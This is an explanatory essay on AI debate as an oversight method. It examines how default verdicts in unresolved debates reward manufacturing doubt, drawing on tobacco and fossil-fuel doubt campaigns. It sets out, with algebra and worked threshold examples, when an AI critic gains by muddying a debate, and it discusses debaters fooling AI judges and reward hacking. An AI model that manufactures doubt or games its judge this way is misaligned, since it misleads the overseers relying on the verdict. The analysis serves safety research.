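# Manufactured doubt in AI debate when an unresolved contest goes to a default verdict

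## AI debate and the verdict when neither side has made its case

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. In training, the judge's verdict determines each debater's reward. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018. It is one approach to scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

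Most versions of AI debate have to produce a winner even when the arguments settle nothing. Something other than the evidence then decides the winner, and a debater favoured by that arrangement can gain by keeping the question open. One way to do this is to manufacture doubt, which means raising doubt because it helps them win, whether or not the evidence supports it. An AI system can learn to do this without intending anything, if doing it earned more reward in training than not doing it.

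### Why anyone would want AI systems to argue

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) begin with how people teach machines. People can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to imitate. If they cannot perform a task, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, they may still be able to grade the machine's attempts. For other tasks, they cannot even grade the result, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to spot. Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose training a system to point out flaws as well as give answers. But a claimed flaw may itself be wrong, so someone must be able to answer it, and someone else must be able to answer that reply, which leads to debate. In an announcement dated 3 May 2018, also titled *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI gave the aim as training AI systems on tasks far more advanced than people can manage while keeping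 them in line with human preferences.

The worry has since become more practical. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that once AI systems match people across many tasks, people may no longer be able to judge their actions efficiently, which would make human feedback a poor way to steer them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about experiments at Google DeepMind, add that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). People can't grade that much text as fast as training requires, so developers use AI judges. But fooling an AI judge is often easier than doing the task, and a system trained only on the judge's scores tends to learn to fool the judge.

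In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, perhaps after being told to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. The system trains through self-play, arguing against a copy of itself, and learns from the verdicts to do whatever wins. Self-play also keeps the two sides equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the argument.

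All of this depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every merit of both places. If each always picks its best reply, the end of that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

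Formally, let *H* be a judge who reads a question *q* and some arguments and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". With a single debater, the answer passes if some argument *x* gives *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. With an opponent who may reply, it passes only if there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can decide every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A single unopposed argument lets the same judge decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

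*H* has two possible outputs. This does no harm in the theorem, because perfect play always ends at a point that *H* can check. Real debates may end at a point the judge cannot check, and a judge who may answer only 1 or 0 will still give one of those answers.

Results so far are mixed on whether lying is the harder job. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people, while a single adviser arguing for one answer gave no improvement. AI judges did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people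 judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Rewriting one side's speeches with padding, jargon, fallacies or early anchoring moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect.

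In both studies the judges had to choose. A participant in the Carro experiments could report zero confidence but still had to name one of two statements as correct.

### Rival answers, or one answer and a critic

Those two studies use the format closest to the 2018 proposal, in which two debaters defend rival answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also used this format for training, and reported the first evidence that training language models to win debates can make judges more accurate.

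Much of the recent work uses a different format, in which one debater, the proposer, puts forward an answer and the other, the critic, attacks it. The judge then accepts or rejects the answer. This format suits open-ended work better, since a piece of code or a research plan seldom comes with a competing answer. The research group Arcadia Alignment describes the proposer as maximising the judge's final score and the critic as minimising it.

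In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn this into a constant-sum reward, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. They run the AI judge eight times on each debate. If a fraction *r* of the votes favours the proposer, the proposer receives *r* and the critic 1 − *r*, so with six votes out of eight the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The truth affects the reward only through the votes, so the critic receives as much when the judge rejects a correct answer as when it rejects a wrong one.

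Debates between rival answers also use constant-sum reward, but there each debater has its own answer to protect. If two debaters in a detective debate accuse different suspects and both rely on the only witness, a debater who argues that the witness has a poor memory weakens both accusations and may gain nothing. A critic has no answer of its own to protect, so it benefits from any doubt that lowers the judge's confidence in the answer it is attacking, including general doubts that would apply to almost any answer.

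The critic also loses a freedom that Irving and colleagues thought important. They let debaters choose what to argue for, and even argue for the same thing, so that nobody had to lie. Many later experiments with rival answers remove this freedom by assigning sides. Under constant-sum reward, a critic can agree with the proposer only by conceding the reward to the proposer.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton knowingly accept this. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and allow that it may lie, because only the proposer's first answer is used in deployment and they want that answer to withstand the strongest attack available. They also note that the critic sees the solution before it writes, whereas the proposer must prepare for an attack it has not seen. This is reasonable as long as the judge can tell a good attack from a bad one. A later section looks at what trained critics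 did.

The asymmetry comes from how the debaters are rewarded, not from the presence of a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, and let both debaters win or both lose. A critic that endorses a correct answer therefore gains nothing if the judge rejects it. However, they tested judges' verdicts without training any debaters, so their results do not show how training to win would change such a critic.

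### A debate that settles nothing

A debate is inconclusive when the judge lacks enough reason to decide for either side under the debate's rules. The default verdict is the one that then applies, and it determines the reward.

Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. On the holiday question, a debater could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and the opponent would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. They also recognized that debate would be useless if the winning move were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and that an observer would notice this only in extreme cases. Many later protocols drop the option altogether. In the Google DeepMind experiments, for example, the judge must name one of the two debaters the winner.

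Suppose an AI proposer has changed a payment service's software so that it can handle several payments at once, and claims that the change is safe to release. The critic replies that under heavy traffic two payments could update the same account at the same moment, and one of them would be lost. The proposer points to a lock in the code that prevents this and to a full set of passing tests. The critic answers that no test reproduced such traffic and that the lock might expire early. The judge has read everything and cannot tell who is right.

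Suppose the company follows one of two rules, "release unless a fault is shown" or "hold unless shown safe", and rewards the debaters based on the outcome.

| What the judge finds | Release unless a fault is shown | Hold unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| The critic has shown a fault | Hold. Critic 1, proposer 0 | Hold. Critic 1, proposer 0 |
| The proposer has shown the change to be safe | Release. Proposer 1, critic 0 | Release. Proposer 1, critic 0 |
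| Neither | **Release. Proposer 1, critic 0** | **Hold. Critic 1, proposer 0** |

The rules differ only in the bottom row. In that row, the critic gets full reward under the "hold" rule without having found a fault, whether or not the lock really expires early. Under the "release" rule, the proposer gets full reward without having shown that the change is safe, so a proposer can benefit from code that is hard to inspect.

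### Where the default comes from

In this example the default comes from a written rule, as it does in court, where the side with the burden of proof loses if it fails to make its case. In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, the honest side won less often when a rule of this kind favoured the liar. Two programs, one honest and one lying, argued over the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing a few pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. In one version the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two claims. In the other the liar named nothing, the judge could guess any of the ten digits, and every wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. With six pixels revealed, the honest side won 88.9% of games in the first version and 74.4% in the second. With four pixels, it won 85.2% and 59.7%. The default does not account for the whole gap,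 because a liar who names no digit can also change its story midway.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also set a default unintentionally. If neither side has made its case about the payment software, a judge who requires proof before saying yes will answer "no" to both "Is the change safe?" and "Has the critic found a fault?", but the first "no" holds the change and the second releases it. The instructions that Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge award the win to the proposer if the final answer is correct and to the critic if it is incorrect, with no provision for a judge who cannot decide. They also tell the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced published result without proving it. This guards against invented theorems, a real hazard with language models, but it also gives the critic the win when the cited theorem is genuine and the answer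 is right. Another line favors the proposer by warning the judge that the critic has orders to find flaws even in correct solutions.

Judges also have leanings of their own. Elasky and colleagues showed AI judges a proposed answer with no argument attached. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted too few of the correct answers, while the Qwen and Gemini judges, in the pairings where debate helped, erred towards accepting. Swapping one judge for another can therefore move the starting point from one side to the other, although the test doesn't directly measure what each judge does when unsure, since the judges were also trying to check the answers. People differ too. Under the same written rule, an engineer who has just been through a disastrous release will tend to hold the payment change, and one with a deadline will tend to let it through. Such a default is harder to find than a written one.

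The default can also be whatever happens while the question stays open. If the payment change is waiting for approval, the old software keeps running, so a judge who reaches no verdict has in effect held the change. If the company released the change last week and the debate is about withdrawing it, the lack of a verdict leaves it in place. This matters when a debate controls a decision, which it did not in the Google DeepMind training runs, where the verdict was used only as reward. When a debate does control a decision, this default sets a debater's incentive only if the reward depends on the action taken, and a company could instead hold the change and reward neither side.

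These influences can conflict. The payment company may have adopted "release unless a fault is shown", a default that favours the proposer, and then appointed a nervous judge who treats any unanswered worry as a fault. The judge keeps holding changes despite the default, and the critic is trained on those verdicts.

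## How tobacco and fossil fuel companies gained from unsettled science

For most of the twentieth century, an American company could sell cigarettes without first showing that they were safe. People who wanted to restrict smoking had to show that it was harmful. The disputed claim was therefore "smoking causes cancer". The medical researchers who made this claim were in the position of the proposer in an AI debate, and the companies were in the position of the critic. The companies had no claim of their own to prove, and they kept selling cigarettes while the question stayed open.

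### Keeping the question open

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the publication with the largest circulation in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the panic that followed in the industry. The presidents of five companies met in 1953 and jointly hired a public relations firm. The federal appeal ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009) recounts evidence that they also agreed never to advertise one company's cigarettes as less dangerous than another's, a claim that would have admitted there was a danger.

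On 4 January 1954, the tobacco companies responded to the evidence against smoking with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), they wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", but they cited no study showing that smoking was safe. They argued that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which ones mattered, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". The statistics, they said, could apply just as well to many other aspects of modern life. They added that over 300 years critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease and had dropped the charges one by one "for lack of evidence". These arguments lower a reader's confidence that smoking is harmful without giving any reason to believe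 it is safe.

In the copy of their statement that PBS published, the companies wrote that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research, even when its results were inconclusive. This let them call the research inconclusive while appearing to take it seriously. They also promised to pay for more research, through a committee headed by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", which helped them put off any decision. The committee hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. According to Weatherall and colleagues, it mainly found, funded and promoted research that contradicted the growing consensus. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

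In 1969 the writer of an internal proposal at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* tentatively attributes the document to a marketing supervisor. The writer proposed cigarette advertisements that carried text about smoking and disease, and the company later tested such advertisements on focus groups. The writer hoped that a controversy would create an opening for "the real facts about smoking and health", and so may have believed that the science favoured the company. But doubt would help to keep people smoking even if the "real facts" never emerged.

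Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the same approach in a 1972 memo. SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* quotes him as saying that the industry had defended itself in litigation, politics and public opinion by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Doubt worked in all three because each had a default that suited the companies. A smoker who sued had to prove that cigarettes had caused the illness. A legislator who wanted a new restriction had to assemble a majority for it. A smoker who was unsure could keep smoking. The Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* quotes a senior Philip Morris executive as saying that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

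The US government sued nine manufacturers and two trade organizations in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written with organised crime in mind. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had knowingly deceived the public for more than 50 years. She also found that they had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. Philip Morris and its parent company responded that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But on appeal, the companies' lawyer told the judges that the companies had not challenged any of Kessler's factual findings. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling in 2009, but dismissed the trade organizations from the case and sent four points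 about the remedies back to the trial court.

There is very strong evidence of what the companies knew and were trying to do, but weaker evidence of how much difference the doubt made. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and that the companies gave a lot of money to politicians. Regulation might have come slowly even without the manufactured doubt.

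### Oil companies and the climate

In climate policy, emissions continued by default. Nobody had to show that burning oil was safe for the climate before burning it, but any limit on emissions required a new law or treaty.

Exxon's own scientists projected global warming while many of the company's advertisements expressed doubt about it. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that company scientists recorded or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and reported in *Science* in 2023 that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the scientists projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes sorted the company's documents by their position on whether climate change was real and caused by people. Among documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones accepted this. Only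 12% of the company's opinion-style newspaper advertisements did, and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled the public.

Two strategy memos show why doubt was worth paying for. In April 1998, a few months after governments had agreed the Kyoto Protocol to limit emissions, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, drafted a communications plan. The group defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens and the media to recognize uncertainties in climate science, which did not require anyone to believe that emissions were harmless. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republican politicians to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate. He warned that if voters thought the science was settled, their views on global warming would change to match. Luntz was working for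 a political party, not an oil company, but his advice relied on the same default.

Nieman Reports describes a blunter approach, in which industries linked to warming dismissed unfavourable studies, even good ones, as "junk science" and argued that regulation would be premature.

As with tobacco, doubt was only one obstacle. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, US senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or seriously harmed the American economy. Senators could fully accept the science and still hold that position.

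### When an inconclusive result is a victory

Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, give the general argument behind both histories. Scientists can show that a hypothesis is false, but they cannot prove one true beyond all doubt, and most findings about health or the environment are probabilistic and somewhat ambiguous. If opponents of regulation persuade an agency to wait until the science unambiguously justifies a rule, the agency will rarely act, because the evidence will rarely meet that standard. The opponents do not need to win the scientific argument, because the profitable activity continues, often for decades, while the argument remains unresolved.

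David Michaels, who saw such tactics as a US government official, explains why they appeal to companies in Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*. Once a company has established a controversy, he says, "you can fight over the science rather than having to deal with the policy". One of his cases is beryllium, a toxic metal. The Department of Energy eventually updated its limits on workers' exposure, but when the article appeared, the agency responsible for private workplaces was still applying a limit from 1949.

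The argument depends on the default as well as on the demanding standard. Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* gives two examples from December 2004. On the 21st, a federal task force reported that it "could not be sure" that prescription drugs imported from Canada would be safe, and recommended that importing them remain illegal. On the 22nd, the US Forest Service decided that it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. Uncertainty kept the imports banned but loosened the rules on logging, the same difference as between "hold unless shown safe" and "release unless a fault is shown" in the payment software example. Freudenburg picked these examples to make a political point, and both agencies may have had other reasons.

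Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson call their survey of past controversies exploratory. It covers disputes that others had already documented, so it cannot show how often a demand for more certainty is a tactic and how often it is reasonable. Some suspected hazards turn out to be harmless, and a regulator who never waited for better evidence would restrict many of those too.

### How a judge can go wrong on true evidence

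The tobacco companies told lies that others could expose. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test whether a campaign could succeed using only genuine results, when policymakers correctly update their beliefs on everything they see.

In the model, a group of scientists compares two options. Option A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Option B is new and succeeds slightly more often, at *p* = 0.5 + *ε*, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either slightly above or slightly below a half. Accepting that B is better represents accepting the conclusion that an industry opposes.

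Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, the scientists who think B is probably better try it *n* times. Those who prefer A use A and learn nothing new about B. Everyone shares results with their neighbours in a network and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A run ends when all the scientists are almost certain of B or all have given up on it.

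Policymakers do no tests. They start out sceptical, with a confidence in B between 0 and 0.5, and update by the same rule on the results of the scientists they listen to. The model then adds a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results but shows policymakers only the studies in which B happened to do badly.

The effect comes from the way the evidence adds up. If a study finds *x* successes in *n* tries, its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that result is if B is better than if B is worse, is

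((0.5 + *ε*) / (0.5 − *ε*))^(2*x* − *n*)

and a policymaker multiplies the odds on B by this number. With *p* = 0.55 and ten tries, six successes raise the odds by a factor of about 1.5, and four successes lower them by the same factor.

If 20 scientists each test B ten times a round at *p* = 0.55, each study has a 26% chance of finding four successes or fewer. The propagandist therefore gets about five genuine but misleading studies to pass on every round. A policymaker who listens to the propagandist and ten of the scientists will, on average, grow more confident that B is worse, while the scientists still converge on the truth. To move toward the truth on average, the policymaker has to listen to at least 16 of the 20. If each scientist runs 100 tests a round instead of ten, listening to two of them is enough.

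Weatherall and colleagues simulated many such cases, with 4 to 50 scientists, 1 to 1,000 tests per scientist per round, success rates for B from 0.51 to 0.7, and 1,000 runs for each setting. They left out the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong option, which were never more than 10%. Across a wide range of settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist did best when B was only slightly better than A, when studies were small, and when policymakers listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist if the policymakers still listened to the same number, because a larger community produces more misleading studies for the propagandist to collect.

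Every extra round of scientific disagreement also added to the damage when the propagandist's studies outweighed what policymakers were hearing from scientists.

In a second version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the ones that make B look bad. The best strategy on a fixed budget is to run the smallest possible studies. With *p* = 0.55, a propagandist who can pay for 1,000 tests could run 1,000 studies of one test each and publish only the roughly 450 failures, so that B appears never to work. A single study with 1,000 tests would almost certainly favour B, leaving nothing to publish. But selective sharing often worked better than selective publication, especially in a large scientific community working on a hard problem. Selective sharing is also cheaper and less likely to be discredited by its links to industry.

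When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist trying to be fair, some of the effect remained. The journalist was the policymakers' only source and reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the results supporting it were stronger on average, but much more slowly than when they saw all the evidence.

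This result may not apply directly to a judge, because the model's policymakers assess each study rationally but don't account for how it reached them. They treat the propagandist's selection as an ordinary sample, and in the main version they can count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but left the results broadly the same. A policymaker who knew about the selection could discount for it. Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying this, but they warn that some sensible-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources leave people permanently divided.

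The model also covers beliefs and not decisions, so it contains no default. Adding one makes the propagandist's job easier. In the example with 20 scientists, a policymaker who listens to all of them will reach the truth despite the propagandist, but at about a fifth of the speed. If the policymaker will act only when 95% confident, option A stays in place roughly five times as long, and a company that profits from A gains a good deal from the delay even though it eventually loses the argument.

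### An experiment with alternative causes

In his 1972 memo, Panzer also proposed a new message for the public, that cigarettes might not be the hazard critics claimed "because other alternatives are at least as possible" (quoted in Landman, *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*). The alternatives included heredity, air pollution, viruses and stress.

*Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2021) reports five randomised trials of messages about the risks of tobacco, alcohol, sugary drinks and fossil fuels. Participants read a message from either an organization sponsored by the industry concerned or an independent one, without being told the source. The industry message on smoking, a 1992 text from British American Tobacco, called cancer "a very complex disease" and listed diet, viruses, heredity and stress among the many factors associated with it. The independent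 message, from Britain's National Health Service, described smoking as the biggest single risk factor for lung cancer and responsible for more than 70% of cases.

In total, 3,284 people read an industry message and 3,297 an independent one. Those who read the industry messages had 1.60 times the odds of being uncertain about the risk, or certain of something false (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). To put that in percentages, if 20% of the people who read an independent message were uncertain or mistaken, an odds ratio of 1.60 would mean about 29% of those who read an industry message. The effect was larger for people who knew less about the topic:

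| Self-rated knowledge | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not or slightly knowledgeable | 2.24 | 1.61 to 3.12 |
| Moderately knowledgeable | 1.85 | 1.38 to 2.48 |
| Very or extremely knowledgeable | 1.28 | 1.03 to 1.60 |

This is direct evidence that the choice of message matters, but it does not isolate the harm done by the industry texts, because the comparison group read a clear statement of the risk and the study had no group that read nothing. Some of the gap may exist because the independent messages left people better informed. Participants also read only one side, and only once. In a debate, the opponent could reply that the other causes of lung cancer do not make smoking any safer.

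The pattern by knowledge is worrying for AI debate all the same, since its judges know less than the debaters.

### Can anyone tell harmful dissent from the useful kind?

Much of what the industries circulated was true. Lung cancer does have several causes, and the tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected scientist who showed convincingly that asbestos was one of them. His research was sound and important, but Weatherall and colleagues note that it also helped cigarette companies by giving them something else to blame for the disease.

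*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately altering and misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. This definition fits the conduct Judge Kessler described, but it leaves out Hueper's research, the propagandist who shares only real studies, and any AI system that has no agenda. If manufactured doubt is instead defined as doubt that people raise because they benefit from it, some of those doubts will be correct, and we would still need a way to identify the harmful ones.

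The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test in 2015 that does not require anyone to guess at motives. They argued that dissent from a hypothesis damages science when four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field.
- The dissenters are less willing to risk costs to producers than harm to the public.
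- Those costs and harms fall largely on different people.

The tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking meets all four criteria, but Hueper's work on asbestos does not, because it met the standards of its field.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, think no test of this kind is reliable enough to use. In their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, they find problems with treating bad faith, broken standards or unfair risks as signs of harmful dissent. Motives are hard to establish, and a critic with bad motives may be right. Scientists disagree about which standards apply, and people disagree about which risks are acceptable and who should bear them. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that a campaign against harmful dissent would frighten off useful dissenters, and that many disputes that appear to be about science are really about values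 or whether to trust the scientists.

How much this objection matters depends on what happens to dissent that fails the test. If a journal or university excludes people for it, even a modest error rate is serious, and de Melo-Martín and Intemann's caution seems right. The judge of an AI debate only decides how much weight to give one objection in one debate, and the debater who raised it at worst gets a lower reward. But the judge also has less evidence. Every critic has the same motive, so the judge learns nothing from it and has to rely on the objection itself and the standards of the field, which it may not know well.

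### How far the comparison with AI debate holds

In both the industry cases and AI debate, one side benefits from the default outcome when a question stays unresolved, which is enough to give that side an incentive to manufacture doubt. Whether the incentive leads to the same behaviour depends on other features of the two settings, which differ in several ways.

The cigarette companies' opponents were at a disadvantage because the companies had done their own research. The D.C. Circuit recounts evidence that for some time the companies understood better than regulators that low-tar cigarettes were no safer because smokers inhaled more deeply, or smoked more, to get the same nicotine. A company's rivals employed the scientists best placed to expose it, but the 1953 agreement removed the rivals' reason to do so. A constant-sum debate, by contrast, rewards each debater for exposing the other.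 If the critic mentions only the two tests out of 100 that failed, the proposer can point to the 98 that passed. This incentive is probably the best reason to expect AI debate to go better than the tobacco controversy did. But it helps only with doubts that an honest opponent can answer, and some can't be answered within the length of a debate.

The companies also had to persuade many judges, including juries, members of Congress and millions of smokers, and they could give money to some of them. AI debaters face a judge that the developer chose and that they cannot pay, but they may face it in many thousands of training debates. Brown & Williamson tested its advertisements on focus groups before deciding what to print. Training also tests arguments on an audience, but on a far larger scale, and every verdict adjusts the debater. If a judge is too impressed by worries about rare timing errors,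 critics trained with that judge are likely to learn to raise them.

The companies gained from every year that the argument went on, and they could pay for new studies to prolong it. An AI debate ends, so a critic gains nothing from delay itself and has to work with the evidence available during the debate. But the proposer is under the same limit and can't take a month to run the missing experiment. A debate that gives each side the same number of words can also resemble the work of the fair-minded journalist in Weatherall and colleagues' model, who reports one result for each side however much evidence lies behind it. The judge is worse placed than the journalist's readers, who keep reading until they reach the right answer, because the judge has to stop at the end of the transcript.

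Finally, the companies misled the public on purpose. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that their false statements were neither accidents nor sincere attempts to persuade, and the government had to prove intent to win its case. A trained AI critic may have no comparable intention, and no internal memo may exist. But a developer can retrain the same system with the default reversed and see whether it still raises the same doubts, a test nobody could run on the tobacco industry.

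## When leaving a debate unresolved pays a debater

The critic in the payment software debate can either explain exactly how a payment might be lost, so that the judge can decide whether that could happen, or raise one worry after another until the judge can't tell who is right. Training will favour whichever approach earns more reward, and simple algebra shows when that is the second. The payment software figures in this section are illustrative, not measured.

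### What confusion is worth

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Let *q* be a debater's chance of winning if it argues clearly, *d* its reward if the debate is inconclusive, *m* the chance that muddying makes the debate inconclusive, and *k* the cost of muddying. A debater that argues clearly can expect a reward of *q*. If it muddies instead, it can expect

*md* + (1 − *m*)*q* − *k*

because a failed attempt leaves its chance of winning where it was. Muddying pays when this is more than *q*, which simplifies to

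*m*(*d* − *q*) > *k*

Under the rule "hold unless shown safe", an inconclusive debate gives the critic the full reward, so *d* = 1. Suppose the change is safe and the critic would win a clear argument only 20% of the time. If muddying the argument works 40% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.05, it raises the critic's expected reward by 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.27, so the critic should muddy.

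Now suppose the change would lose payments, and the critic would win a clear argument 90% of the time. Muddying gains the critic only 0.04, less than the cost, but if the cost fell to 0.02, the critic would benefit from muddying here too. The side favoured by the default can gain from confusion even when it is right, because judges sometimes reject good arguments. The company would then correctly hold back the unsafe change, but its engineers would not find out what to fix.

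Some evidence suggests that being right does not guarantee winning. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever way it went. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for that alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

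Under "hold unless shown safe", the proposer is in the opposite position, because its *d* is 0 and it can never gain by muddying the debate. Under constant-sum reward, it has as much reason to dispel a doubt as the critic has to raise it, though it may not be able to. Under "release unless a fault is shown", the proposer and critic swap positions. If an inconclusive debate gave each side a reward of 0.5, only a debater that expected to lose a clear argument would have reason to muddy it.

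The cost *k* depends partly on the rules. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward of critics that went over. Under such a limit, a critic that raises vague worries has less room to describe real errors. But a critic facing a correct answer has no real errors to describe, so it loses nothing by being vague. A word limit therefore discourages muddying least when the answer is correct, although it still limits how much doubt the critic can raise.

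A critic might also lose credibility when the judge recognizes an attempt to manufacture doubt. That would seriously hurt an expert witness who appears in the same court every month, but it does little harm to an AI critic if the judge reads each debate with no memory of the others.

### How strong a doubt has to be

The chance *m* depends on how far a doubt has to move the judge. Suppose the judge starts with a credence of 0.7 that the payment change is safe, or odds of 7 to 3. The proposer then points to the lock and the passing tests, which the judge considers four times as probable if the change is safe as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 28 to 3, or a credence of 0.90. If the company releases changes only when the judge is at least 0.8 confident they are safe, the proposer is winning.

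The critic replies that the lock might expire early. The judge treats this doubt as 3 to 1 evidence against the change, meaning a critic would be three times as likely to raise it if the change were unsafe. The odds that the change is safe fall to 28 to 9, a credence of 0.76, so the company holds the change and the critic wins, even though the judge still thinks the change is about three times as likely to be safe as unsafe.

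The critic needs a ratio just above 2.3 to win under this rule, enough to bring the odds of safety below 4 to 1. If the company instead released every change unless the judge was 0.8 confident that it was unsafe, the odds of safety would have to fall to 1 to 4, and the critic would need a ratio above 37. With the same evidence, the critic would have to raise a doubt 16 times as strong.

| How the judge reads the doubt | Credence that the change is safe | Release only if 0.8 confident it is safe | Hold only if 0.8 confident it is unsafe |
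|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.90 | Release | Release |
| 2 to 1 against | 0.82 | Release | Release |
| 3 to 1 against | 0.76 | **Hold** | Release |
| 10 to 1 against | 0.48 | **Hold** | Release |
| 40 to 1 against | 0.19 | Hold | Hold |

The right thresholds for a company depend on how much each kind of mistake would harm it. A debate that leaves the judge between the thresholds is inconclusive, so the default verdict applies.

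The critic can reach 2.3 with several mild doubts instead of a single strong one. Three doubts that the judge reads as 4 to 3 against multiply to about 2.4. Multiplying them is legitimate if they are independent, but if all three rest on the worry that the lock might expire early, the judge has counted one doubt three times. Under the opposite default, the critic would need 13 such doubts, and a judge would be more likely to notice the repetition.

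The critic can also get the change held by arguing only that the proposer's tests are poor evidence, without giving any reason to think the change is unsafe. If the judge assigns the tests and the lock a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, the credence that the change is safe is only 0.78, and the company holds the change. Under the opposite default, this tactic would fail even if the judge disregarded all the proposer's evidence, because the credence would return to 0.7, far above the 0.2 at which the company would hold the change.

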